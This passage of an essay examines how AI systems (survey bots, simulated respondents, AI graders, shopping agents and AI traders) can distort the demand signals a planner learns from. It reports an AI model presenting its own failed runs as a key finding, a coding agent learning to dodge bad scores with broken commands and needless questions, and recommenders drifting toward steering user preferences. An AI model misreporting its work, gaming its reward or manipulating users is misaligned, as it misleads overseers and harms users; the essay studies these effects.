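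Zhang and colleagues also showed that suspected AI answers can change a survey's results. When participants rated how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, the Mechanical Turk group averaged 2.33 and people tested in person averaged 0.86. After the researchers removed the answers that failed their tests, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. Part of that drop may reflect real opinions, since people who cheat with AI probably find it more acceptable than others.

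### Simulated customers

Some researchers openly replace human participants with a language model, for example by asking it to answer as a 40-year-old teacher from Ohio. *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?* lists market research among the uses of such simulations and describes the results so far as mixed.

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) compared ChatGPT's answers in different roles with a survey of Americans' political attitudes. The averages were close, but ChatGPT's answers varied too little. *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence* describes the same problem in later research. It recommends using simulated respondents to find badly worded questions before a survey, but says they can't replace people for measuring how common something is.

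Simulated customers can mislead a planner if they vary too little in what they would pay, even when their average is right. Suppose people would pay $5 for a jar of jam on average, and the amounts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $2. About 16% would pay $7 or more. If the simulated customers have the same average but a standard deviation of $1, only 2.3% would pay that much. A planner that relied on them would make about a seventh of the jam that people would buy at $7.

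More detailed profiles may help. *Simulating Public Opinion* found that demographics alone are often not enough, and added people's attitudes and moral views. But someone has to collect those first, usually by asking people. The simulation could then get more use out of each answer, which would be valuable if human answers were expensive. It wouldn't show that the teacher from Ohio had stopped eating jam last week unless something in its data had already changed with her tastes.

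### AI models as graders

Developers also use AI models in place of the people who compare outputs. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, tested such a grader on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects such as animations and floor plans. Human evaluators decide whether a client would accept the AI's work. According to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an AI grader matched the human acceptance rate of about 3% on four earlier models, because the researchers had adjusted it to do so. They then applied it to two newer models:

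| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI grader |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The grader still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it was useful for comparing models but not for deciding whether their work was good enough. In one project, GPT-5.5 presented an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude. A grader had to open the 3D model in the right software to notice, and AI agents still struggle with such software.

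A planner that used AI to grade grocery carts could have the same problem. People might have checked the grader on last year's carts, but an improved assistant would produce carts that looked better in ways that were new to the grader. The planner would need new human judgments to measure how much less accurate the grades had become.

AI graders also favour their own work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested eight models as judges of medical answers that the same models had written. Each judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. Giving the judges a marking guide didn't remove the bias. The study compared the ranks that different judges gave the same answer, which largely avoids a problem raised in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026): a model might prefer its own text because that text is better.

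A comment on *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* suggests that models do this because checking an answer partly means answering the same question again. A model that wrote a wrong answer is likely to repeat its mistake and mark the answer correct. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* recommends using several judges from different companies, which should reduce this problem, though models trained on similar text may share some mistakes.

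*LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* reports that models also favour their own text over people's. If a planner let such a model choose between a cart the model had filled and one a customer had filled, the planner might conclude that the customer should stop shopping, even if the customer's cart was better.

Models can also misjudge what a result means. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. In an earlier round of these tests, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set the limit on how much text they could produce too low, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as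 a key finding about the models' abilities. A planner could misread its customers in the same way. If its website made returns difficult, few people would send anything back, and the planner might take this as evidence that they were satisfied.

### Predictions that change behaviour

Even when people make their own choices and report them honestly, the planner may have influenced what they chose. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) defines a prediction as performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge her more interest, which makes default more likely. House-price estimates may also affect sale prices.

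Developers usually deal with changing data by retraining the model. If the model itself causes the changes, retraining changes the data again. Perdomo and colleagues asked when this process settles, so that training on the newest data returns the same model. They proved that it does if

ε < γ/β

The three symbols measure how strongly the data react to the model and how strongly the model reacts to the data:

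- ε is the sensitivity of the data. If ε is 0.5, changing the model by one unit shifts the data by at most half a unit.
- γ measures how sharply the model's error rises as it moves away from the best fit. A large γ means that the data clearly favour one model over its neighbours.
- β limits how quickly the slope of the error curve can change when the model or the data change. A small β keeps a slight change in the data from having a large effect on training.

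When the condition holds, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the settling point by at most εβ/γ. When the condition fails, the model may never settle. Suppose a traffic app predicts that a road will be jammed, so drivers avoid it. The app retrains and predicts a clear road, so everyone takes it and the jam appears. Perdomo and colleagues give a mathematical example in which the prediction alternates between two values forever. Trial-and-error pricing also swung back and forth when the planning board reacted too strongly to shortages.

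### How a two-point error becomes eighteen

A settled prediction can still be badly wrong. Suppose 40% of a grocery service's customers want oat milk. Each month, the service's assistant estimates demand from the share who bought it, then recommends it to 2 percentage points more customers than that. A share m of customers follow the assistant's recommendations, and the rest choose for themselves. If both groups have the same tastes, then in percentages

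next estimate = (1 − m) × 40 + m × (current estimate + 2)

The table shows what happens if the assistant starts with the correct estimate.

| Months | Half follow (m = 0.5) | 90% follow (m = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 41% | 41.8% |
| 5 | 41.9% | 47.4% |
| 10 | 42.0% | 51.7% |
| 20 | 42.0% | 55.8% |
| Eventually | 42% | 58% |

The estimate settles at 40 + 2m/(1 − m), where m is the share of customers who follow the assistant. The assistant's 2-point error adds 2 points to measured demand when half the customers follow it and 18 points when 90% do.

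In this example the sensitivity ε is m, because raising the estimate by one point raises next month's purchases by m points. If the assistant is trained to minimise squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is m < 1. Retraining therefore settles even if 90% of customers follow the recommendations. The assistant then predicts that 58% will buy oat milk, and 58% do, so its records show no error even though 18% of the customers are buying oat milk they would not otherwise have chosen.

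The customers who ignore the assistant keep its estimate from rising further. If everyone followed it, the estimate would rise by 2 points a month until the assistant recommended oat milk to everybody. Removing the 2-point error would then stop the rise, but it wouldn't correct an estimate that was already wrong. An estimate that started at 55% would stay there, because nobody would be making the independent choices that could bring it back to 40%.

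The example assumes that the assistant pools everyone's purchases. If it had a record of who followed its advice, it could estimate the correct 40% from the other customers' purchases alone. This may be difficult in practice, because a customer can follow one recommendation and ignore the next, and people who ignore advice may have different tastes from those who follow it.

### Why accuracy is a risky goal

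Retraining picks the model that best fits the data produced under the previous one. A more ambitious developer might look for the model that will have the smallest error once people have reacted to it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively optimal, and use the example of a biased coin to show that it can differ from the model that retraining settles on.

The same formulas can describe shoppers. Suppose that half the customers are families, and that 70% of families and 30% of other customers would buy oat milk if the assistant predicted 50% for both. Each point that a group's prediction moves above or below 50% changes the share who buy by 0.2 points in the same direction. Retraining settles when the assistant predicts 75% for families and 25% for the others, because those are the shares who then buy oat milk.

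But the squared error is smallest when the assistant predicts 83% for families and 17% for the others. After those predictions, 77% of families and 23% of the others buy oat milk, so both predictions are too extreme. The average error is still lower, because the customers in each group have become more alike and therefore easier to predict. A developer who rewarded the assistant only for accuracy would reward it for making its customers more predictable.

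Perdomo and colleagues proved that the two kinds of model stay close when predictions have little effect on the data and the error measure meets certain conditions. A service with little influence over its customers can therefore mostly ignore the difference, but it matters more as people hand over more of their decisions.

### Preferences that a system can change

In this theory, deploying the same model always produces the same data, no matter what came before. But a month of salty food may change what people enjoy the next month. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), by Micah Carroll and co-authors, includes such changes in a mathematical model of AI decisions.

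The usual starting point is a Markov decision process, a model in which a system takes actions that may change the situation, and a fixed reward function scores the results. Carroll and co-authors let the reward function change too, including in response to the system's actions. The same dinner can then get different scores depending on whether a person judges it by her present tastes or by those she will have in a year.

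Suppose a shopper now values a fresh dinner at 6 and a ready meal at 2. If her assistant orders ready meals for a year, she will come to value them at 9. An assistant that maximises her eventual satisfaction would order the ready meals, although she would object today. One that uses her present tastes would order fresh dinners, but it would refuse to help her learn to like olives. A third might act only when her present and future tastes agree, but then it might do very little.

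Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what the system should aim for. Each definition either could allow undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. Measuring preferences more accurately therefore can't solve the problem alone, because someone has to decide which of a person's preferences should count.

A system can do all of this without intending to. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes earlier research on recommenders that gain an incentive to move people's preferences toward whatever is easiest to satisfy. If a service trains its assistant to increase long-term ratings, and people who love ready meals give higher ratings, training will favour behaviour that makes more people love ready meals. The company's interests can have the same effect. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*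 (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for the process by which a system's objectives gradually become its users' preferences. The planner would then find real demand for the products it had been promoting, and honest survey answers would confirm it.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes capping how much a system may shift people's preferences, both at each step and in total. The shift is the difference between the preferences people are expected to have under the system and those they would have under a baseline. A grocery service, for example, might let its assistant raise the share of customers who like ready meals by at most 1 percentage point a month and 5 points overall.

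The baseline is hard to establish because nobody can observe what the same customers would have liked without the assistant. The service could compare them with people who don't use the assistant, as long as enough of those people remained and the assistant's advice hadn't reached them through friends or changed what shops sell. A cap also limits good and bad influence equally.

### When influence is good advice

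The last objection is serious, because people often want others to influence their tastes. A good bookseller sells people books they would never have picked up, and the buyers are glad. *Constructive Alignment* likewise treats preference change as natural. Its main concern is large or rapid shifts that the system causes, especially if they leave people worse off.

Some of the increase in demand for oat milk may also be real. Of the 18 percentage points the assistant added, perhaps 10 come from customers who tried oat milk and preferred it, and 8 from customers who never check their carts. The correct estimate of demand would then be 50%, and an assistant that kept using the original 40% would be ignoring what its customers had learned. Purchase records show 58% however much of the increase is real.

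The service could learn more by withdrawing its recommendation from a random group of customers and having them choose their own milk. If purchases in this group fell to 40%, the other 18 points had come from people accepting whatever the assistant suggested. If they fell to 50%, the advice probably had a lasting effect on 10% of customers. Even a lasting effect wouldn't prove that these customers had learned what they like, because someone who has been getting oat milk for a year may keep buying it out of habit, without having compared it with anything else since the assistant first ordered it.

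## Market prices when AI agents buy, sell and trade

A grocery assistant that persuades its customers to buy oat milk distorts one company's records. If AI agents shop for enough households, the same kind of error distorts the market price, which every other shop, farm and planner also relies on. The market survives in this case, and prices still respond to supply and demand as Hayek described, but AI agents decide part of the demand.

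### How much agents buy

In December 2026, OpenAI opened its Dots, agents that can make purchases through accounts the user connects, to subscribers paying $20 a month (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). Their best-known rival is Meta's Muse, for which more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Fewer people use it regularly. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported that, a few weeks after the launch, a little over 3 million people gave Muse at least one instruction a week.

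AI agents still buy very little. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in agent orders from Black Friday to Cyber Monday 2026. Stripe had processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same days a year earlier, which would put the agents' share at roughly 0.05%. Other counts are also small. *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Adyen, another payment company, put the share below 0.5%, and *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) gives one order in 6,150.

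Growth from this low base has been very fast. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), from Forter, a company that screens online orders for fraud, found that agents placed orders during the week of Black Friday at 197 times the previous year's peak-season level. Ndidi Oteh, head of the consulting firm Accenture's marketing business, told Lichtenberg's magazine that she expects agents to make about 10% of purchases around Cyber Monday 2027. That would require at least tenfold growth in a year, and only 9% of consumers in Accenture's own survey were open to fully autonomous shopping.

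Counting agent orders also misses much of AI's influence, because the shop records a human purchase when a chatbot chooses the kettle and the customer clicks "buy". Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, while 23% trust it to handle transactions. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that visits to American retail sites from AI services rose 91% in a year.

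Oteh expects people to let agents buy travel first, and then things that take little thought, such as paper towels. If she is right, planners would at first lose signals they could easily do without. Early data from Forter's network only partly fit her prediction. The average agent order was $218, compared with $98 for orders people placed directly, and only about a quarter of agent orders were under $50. Travel orders were the largest, at $509 on average, but agents also spent $249 on a typical order of physical goods, far more than household staples like paper towels usually cost.

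### When agents' mistakes cancel out

An agent that misjudges its user's wants can do two kinds of damage, as Hadfield and Koh explain. The user gets a worse basket than she could have had at the same prices. And if enough agents make mistakes, prices may change and stop reflecting how much people want one thing compared with another. Hadfield and Koh give two conditions that together prevent this damage to prices:

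- The market is large, so each consumer has little effect on the price.
- The agents' mistakes average zero and are independent of one another.

Suppose 1,000 households each want 50 kilos of flour a year, and each household's agent orders too much or too little, with a standard deviation of 10 kilos. If the mistakes average zero in the long run, the typical error in the average order is

σ × √[(1 + (n − 1) × ρ) ÷ n]

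Here σ is the typical size of one agent's mistake, n is the number of households and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' mistakes. The table shows the result in kilos.

| Correlation between mistakes | 1,000 households | 1,000,000 households |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.3 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

When households make independent mistakes, one household's extra flour offsets another's shortage, and the average is off by less than 1%. When their mistakes have a correlation of 0.3, the average is off by 11%, and adding households barely reduces the error, as with reviews whose errors are correlated. If a 1% change in price changes both the amount buyers want and the amount millers supply by 1%, an 11% rise in orders raises the price by about 5.5%.

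The damage depends on the agents' share of purchases. At 0.05%, the effect of an 11% error is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in demand. The same error adds about 1% to total demand when agents make 10% of purchases, and about 10% when they make 90%.

A market with millions of households can behave like one with few buyers if a few agents do the buying. In the last week of November 2026, Muse placed 53% of the agent orders on Forter's network, xAI's Grok 19% and ChatGPT 18%. Two agent orders picked at random had about a 35% chance of coming from the same product. Two households that share an agent won't necessarily make identical mistakes, since the agent has different information about each of them. But an update that made Muse overrate bulk packs would affect all its users on the same day.

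Hadfield and Koh mention systematic bias toward certain marketplaces and manipulation by outsiders as likely sources of shared mistakes. An agent's business model could be another. Muse is free, and Landymore reports that Meta is counting on transaction fees to cover its cost, so Meta earns more when the agent buys something than when it advises its user to keep what they have. A second AI that checked the cart might share the first one's blind spots, as Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) warn in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*.

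### Why unbiased estimates can still distort demand

Hadfield and Koh's second condition has to hold for what agents buy, and this is harder to achieve than unbiased estimates of what people want. Suppose a coat costs $60 and is worth $50 to the average person, with a standard deviation of $10 across people, so about 16% would buy it. Each agent estimates what the coat is worth to its user, and the estimates are right on average, with independent errors of about $10.

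If the agents buy whenever their estimate exceeds $60, they buy coats for 24% of people, which is 1.5 times the share who want one. More people value the coat at slightly under $60 than at slightly over it, so errors push more estimates above $60 than below it. An agent that allowed for its own uncertainty would move each estimate toward the average and buy for only 8% of people.

The careful agent makes the best choice it can for each user, given what it knows. Yet a coat maker who looked at sales would underestimate by half how many people want the coat. This kind of error would be largest for unusual goods, because the agent needs strong evidence before it buys something most people don't want. The error shrinks when the agent knows more about each user or asks her what she wants.

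### Agents in simulated shops

Experiments with earlier models suggest that agents share some mistakes. In 2025 Amine Allouah and co-authors built a mock online shop and randomly varied each product's position, price, rating and labels. All the models they tested favoured products in the top row, though their preferred columns differed. The models were also less likely to choose products labelled "sponsored". In a market with several models, the column preferences would partly cancel out, but the top-row preference would not.

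Sellers can exploit such habits. Allouah and co-authors found that an AI working for a seller could win substantial market share by making small changes to a product's description. The factory's sales would then rise because the description suited a popular model, but the factory might take the rise as evidence of what people want.

Microsoft researchers simulated a market, called Magentic Marketplace, in which AI customers looked for suppliers and AI businesses answered them. The best models came close to the ideal result when search worked perfectly, but they did worse as the market grew. They also tended to accept the first offer, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as better quality. Newer models may no longer do this, but it would be bad for prices because a firm with a better product gains nothing if customers' agents stop looking before they reach it.

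Algorithmic pricing creates a different problem because it can make prices a worse guide to costs. Hadfield and Koh review experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. They also cite evidence from German petrol stations, where algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. One explanation is that the algorithms don't explore enough. An algorithm that has rarely tried a low price may never learn that it would be profitable, and forcing it to experiment brings prices down. A planner that used petrol prices to estimate the cost of supplying petrol would overestimate that cost.

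Agents that haggle could also hide information. Hadfield and Koh point out that people gain from sending a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal than they are, and that with AI they can choose almost any degree of stubbornness. Suppose a sofa is worth $500 to a buyer and $400 to its owner. The buyer tells her agent never to go above $420, and the owner tells his never to go below $480. They miss a deal that would have left them $100 better off in total, and someone reading the record could conclude that nobody wanted the sofa at $450.

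### Whether AI traders can pool what they know

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested whether AI agents can combine their private information by trading. Three agents traded a security that paid 1 if the answer to a question was yes and 0 if no. Each agent received private information, and their combined information determined the answer. An automated dealer was always available to trade and adjusted the price after each trade. If the agents used these price changes to infer what the others knew, the price should have ended near the correct payoff.

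The difficulty came from how much each agent had to infer about the others. The hardest version is based on a puzzle about dirty faces. A father tells his two children that at least one of them has a muddy face. Each can see only the other's face. If Ben's face were clean, Ann would know that hers was muddy, but she sees mud on him, so she can't tell. If Ben hesitates too, he must have seen mud on her. A trader has to make the same kind of inference from another trader's failure to buy.

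Galanis ran 1,772 markets in January 2026 with eight models. The table shows the probability that the final price implied for the correct answer in the median market.

| Difficulty | Probability given to the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Easy and medium | almost 1 |
| Hard | 0.73 |
| Very hard | 0.50 |

In the very hard version, the price was no more accurate than a coin toss. The medians don't show that, at every difficulty level, a minority of markets ended with a price that strongly favored the wrong answer. Letting agents post public messages didn't help, and neither did more rounds of trading. In 99% of markets, the agents revealed less in public than they wrote in their private notes.

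In April 2026 Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then among the strongest models. They did better in the three easier versions. They still failed in the very hard one, but prices stayed near 0.5, whereas prices in weaker models' markets had often strongly favored the wrong answer. This is an improvement for anyone who relies on the price, because a price near 0.5 at least indicates uncertainty. Companies have since released stronger models, so the remaining failure may not last.

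People are not obviously better at this. Most participants in similar experiments manage no more than two steps of reasoning about what others know. Galanis cites Page and Siemroth's study of 664 experimental markets with human traders, in which prices reflected almost all the public information but less than half of the private information.

AI traders can therefore already combine much of the information spread among them, at least in markets with three traders and clear questions. But Galanis gave the agents their private information at the start, so the experiment does not show who would otherwise find it.

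### Who pays to find things out

The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1980 that prices can't reflect all available information if that information costs money to gather. Suppose the price of wheat reflected everything anyone knew about the coming harvest. A trader who spent $1,000 on satellite photographs of the fields would learn nothing she couldn't learn from the price for free. So nobody would buy the photographs, and the price wouldn't reflect the information in them.

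Their solution was that prices reveal only part of what informed traders know, because other trading, unrelated to the harvest, obscures the rest. This leaves the informed traders enough profit to cover their research. In the model, when some traders pay for research and others don't,

uncertainty with the price alone ÷ uncertainty after research = exp(2 × a × c)

Uncertainty here means the variance of the wheat's future value, a measures how strongly traders dislike risk, and c is the cost of research. If a × c is 0.2, traders who look only at the price face 49% more uncertainty than those who paid for research. If AI cuts the cost of research to a tenth, the difference falls to 4%, so the paradox becomes much weaker but never quite disappears.

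The model assumes that everyone who pays for research learns the same true fact. If they all use the same AI model, they may learn the same falsehood. Suppose wheat will be worth $200 a tonne, but a popular AI model misreads photographs of a new variety and predicts $180. Few traders act on the analysis while it is expensive, but most do once it becomes cheap, which moves the price closer to $180 and makes it less accurate.

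Traders can profit by correcting this error, though. Someone who walks through the fields and sees a poor harvest can buy at $180 and sell later at $200. The more traders share the mistake, the more she can earn from it. In theory, traders with independent information should earn good profits in a market full of similar AI traders.

The evidence from finance is mixed. Galanis reviews studies that found algorithmic trading made markets more liquid and helped prices absorb news. But a 2018 study by Weller found that it can reduce how much information traders gather, so prices reflect less about the underlying companies. A plausible reason is that fast algorithms detect an informed trader's orders and copy them before she has earned back the cost of her research. More recently, Dugast and Foucault found that abundant data makes prices more informative. Sheng and co-authors found that hedge funds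 that adopted generative AI earned abnormal returns 2–4% a year higher than others, which suggests that prices don't yet reflect all the information AI can find.

Wrong prices can also be slow to correct when traders have to notice them first. In a field experiment that Galanis cites, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly pushed prices up or down in 817 prediction markets and could still detect the effect after 60 days.

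For consumer goods, the remedy may not work. Wheat traders learn who was right when the harvest comes in, but no similar event reveals that households' agents are ordering too much flour. A speculator who knew about the mistake couldn't profit by betting on a lower price unless she could predict when the households would notice, because the price stays high for as long as the agents keep ordering. A rival agent could attract customers by wasting less of their money, but the customers would have to notice the waste first. Markets are therefore better at correcting AI errors about supply than AI errors about what people want.

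### Zillow's estimates

House prices provide a real-world test of whether an algorithm's errors spread through a market. The American property website Zillow publishes an automatic estimate of each home's value. Sellers consult it when they set an asking price, and the algorithm then uses asking and sale prices to revise its estimates for that home and similar ones. The estimates are therefore performative predictions, meaning that they influence the prices they predict.

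Runshan Fu, Ginger Zhe Jin and Meng Liu studied this loop using updates to Zillow's algorithm, which changed the estimates while the homes stayed the same. Listings and sales responded to the new estimates, and the estimates responded quickly to listings and sales. But in the researchers' simulations, disturbances died out because each step passed on only part of the change. The disruption that followed the declaration of a national emergency in March 2020 also disappeared from the data within a few months.

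How quickly a pricing error fades depends on how much of it carries into the next estimate. Suppose an estimate is $10,000 too high. If 60% of the error reaches the sale price, and half of that carries into the next estimate, the error shrinks to $3,000, then $900, then $270. If 90% of the error survived each round, it would take 22 rounds to fall below $1,000.

Fu, Jin and Liu's result is good news for planners that influence the prices they learn from. But it probably depends on each buyer having reasons to disagree with Zillow. Buyers visited the homes, noticed damp walls and noisy roads, and risked their own savings. If buyers' agents, sellers' agents and lenders all started from the same estimate, more of each error would survive, and the loop might look much more like the second case.

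### When an agent shops better than its user

Human shoppers make mistakes too, many of them correlated. They see the same advertisements, reach for products at eye level and treat $9.99 as much less than $10. A tired parent may buy the same expensive detergent for years because comparing forty bottles isn't worth an evening. Her purchases are then weak evidence of what she would choose if she had the time.

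An agent has time to compare all forty bottles, and it can remember that one of them gave the shopper's son a rash and notice that the large size costs more per wash. Hadfield and Koh expect agents to make searching and checking prices much easier, which would bring real markets closer to the frictionless market of economic theory. If agents also know more than people about what is for sale, sellers have to compete harder. In that case, letting agents do the shopping could make prices a better signal.

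Whether agents make the price more or less reliable depends on the size of buyers' mistakes and how strongly those mistakes are correlated. In a large market, the error left after averaging across buyers is about σ × √ρ, where σ is the typical size of one buyer's error and ρ is the correlation between buyers' errors. Suppose human shoppers typically miss by 20 kilos of flour, with a correlation of 0.1, while agents miss by 10 kilos, with a correlation of 0.3. The error in the average is then 6.3 kilos for people and 5.5 for agents. Agents produce a slightly better price even though their mistakes are more alike, and each household gets a much better order. If the correlation between agents rose to 0.5, their error in the average would be 7.1 kilos, making the price worse than with human shoppers, but the individual orders would still be better. Users would have no reason to complain, so their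 reactions would not warn a planner that the price had become less reliable.

The best case for agents also seems limited to fairly simple goods. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Liang in which AI "clones" search for a partner on people's behalf. The clones can consider an unlimited number of candidates, but they represent their owners imperfectly. When many qualities matter, even small errors make the result worse than if a person had met just two candidates herself. The clone finds someone who suits the clone extremely well, but its small errors about the owner add up across those qualities. More qualities matter in a flat, a holiday or a sofa than in flour, and agents' largest orders so far have been for travel.

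Dai and Koh, also cited by Hadfield and Koh, show that when agents' choices differ from what people want, the change in demand can lower prices enough to leave consumers better off overall. Suppose a woman would pay $12 for her favourite coffee, but her agent switches to another brand whenever the price goes above $9. If many agents do this, the company may cut its price to $9, and she gets the coffee for $3 less than she would have paid. A planner that learned from the new price would conclude that the coffee was worth $9 to her, and might decide that a cheaper bean would do just as well.

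## Obtaining information that no longer arrives as a by-product

The coffee drinker whose agent never pays more than $9 could tell a planner that she would have paid $12. People can still supply much of what their purchases used to reveal, but somebody now has to collect it, and people may answer differently once they know what the planner will do with their answers.

### Corrections and conversations

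The easiest replacement to obtain is what people do and type when an AI system makes a mistake. The programming tool Cursor has a feature called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit, which she can accept or ignore. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, report that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day and that they train it on which suggestions programmers accept.

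Cursor does something similar with Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe turning users' responses into rewards for the model. According to a summary on daily.dev, Cursor released a retrained version every five hours. The agent's edits survived 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The model also learned to avoid bad scores without doing better work, by issuing broken commands or delaying edits with needless questions. A grocery assistant that lost points for every correction might likewise ask customers about every item.

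A written complaint carries more information than a rejected suggestion, but researchers disagree about how useful complaints are for training. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that more than half of users' messages late in long conversations contained feedback. Praise was rare, and some of it came from people pleased that a model had agreed to a harmful request. Training on the content of complaints helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) reports better results from training directly on users' unlabelled follow-up messages.

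Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, offer an explanation for the disappointing results. They had models revise the faulty answers behind 1,000 real complaints, with and without seeing the complaint. A large model fixed 70% of the problems without the complaint and 89% with it, while a small model went from 26% to 53%. These figures are rough, because human checkers agreed only weakly with the AI judge that decided whether a fix had worked. In a cleaner test, the researchers planted errors in good answers, and complaints raised the small model's success rate from 43% to 78%.

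Don-Yehiya and colleagues then looked at real cases where only the revision that used the complaint had fixed the problem. A second AI judge compared the two revisions and preferred the fixed answer just 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. A company that relied on such a judge could conclude that its users' corrections were worthless and stop collecting them.

Only about half of the complaints would have applied to everyone who asked the same question. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan hasn't found an error in the recipe. Developers of general models may want to filter out such remarks, but they would be worth keeping for a grocery planner because they describe what this customer eats.

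Corrections can disappear in the same way as purchases. Tab has data because programmers still type and read code. An agent that writes the whole program gives them fewer suggestions to reject, and they may not notice a bad line until the program fails.

### Paying experts

Companies already spend a lot on human judgment. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Surge AI, which supplies training data, had annual revenue of more than $1 billion, and that its rival Scale AI had sales of $870 million in 2024. Mercor, which hires doctors, lawyers and other professionals to train and test AI models, has since grown very quickly.

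| Mercor | October 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid to experts each day | over $1.5 million | $4 million |
| Average hourly pay | $85 | over $95 |
| Company valuation | $10 billion | $20 billion |

The 2025 figures come from Felicis, a Mercor investor, and the 2026 pay figures from Mercor itself. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reports the new valuation. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, according to a financial document that The Information saw. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarises the document in Chinese. AI model companies supplied about 91% of that revenue, and about two-thirds of it went to the experts.

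At $95 an hour, $4 million a day buys about 42,000 hours of expert work. At one answer a minute, the experts would produce 2.5 million judgments a day, less than 1% of the number of requests Tab handles. Experts are therefore worth hiring where each judgment provides a lot of information. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, the host mentions that Mercor once advertised $150 an hour for a poet. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) argues that models lack two kinds of knowledge: how people do a task, and how a particular company wants it done. Foody runs Mercor and profits if customers believe this, but the second kind resembles the local knowledge Hayek had in mind.

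Developers can also reduce the number of human judgments they need. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained a small model on creative writing, using a second model to imitate experts' judgments. They stopped training when the first model began to exploit the second model's mistakes, then collected new expert comments. The best version achieved 80% of the usual improvement with up to 20 times fewer expert samples, but the method still needed new human input whenever the second model became unreliable.

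Like other raters, though, paid experts don't have to give anything up for the option they favor. A dietitian can say whether a cart of groceries is healthy, but not whether this family would rather have cheaper dinners and a week at the seaside.

### Measuring what happened

A planner could measure results instead of asking for opinions, for example by weighing food waste, counting returned clothes or tracking customers' blood pressure. Measurements cover people who never complain, and a large amount of wasted food is hard to dismiss. But measurements are intrusive, health effects can take years to appear, and the results show only how the planner's own choice turned out. If a family ate the lentils they were sent, the planner still doesn't know whether they would have preferred chickpeas.

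Returns come closest to replacing purchases as a signal, because the customer gets her money back and can spend it on something else. Suppose an agent buys a $60 coat, and returning it would take time the customer values at $8. She should return it if it is worth less than $52 to her. If she keeps it, the planner learns only that it is worth at least $52 to her, and even that assumes she considered returning it. Free collection from her door would make the signal more precise by bringing that threshold closer to $60.

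Measurements become less reliable when the planner starts to pursue them. Ova draws on Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's result that rewarding one measurable part of a job can draw all of a worker's effort away from the rest. The traditional example is a Soviet factory that cast one giant nail to meet a target set in tonnes.

Even trying to reduce food waste can cause the same trouble. Suppose a family buys fresh fish every week for $6, cooks it in seven weeks out of ten, and gets $10 worth of enjoyment each time they cook it. They get $7 of enjoyment a week on average, so the fish is worth buying even though 30% of it ends up in the bin. An assistant that tried only to minimise waste would never buy it.

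### When free statements invite exaggeration

Surveys are fairly cheap and can collect information that no measurement would reveal, such as why someone stopped eating fish or whether they would use a bus route that doesn't exist. They become problematic when planners use the answers to decide who gets what.

Suppose a planner has 120 litres of milk for two villages that each need 80, and divides it in proportion to what each village says it needs. If both are honest, they get 60 litres each. If one claims 160 while the other stays honest, the first gets 80 and the second gets 40. The second village then has an incentive to claim 160 too. If it does, both get 60 litres again, but the planner's estimate of their total need is now 320 litres, twice the true figure. If the planner sets a maximum claim, both villages will claim the maximum in good years and bad, and the claims will carry no information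 about need.

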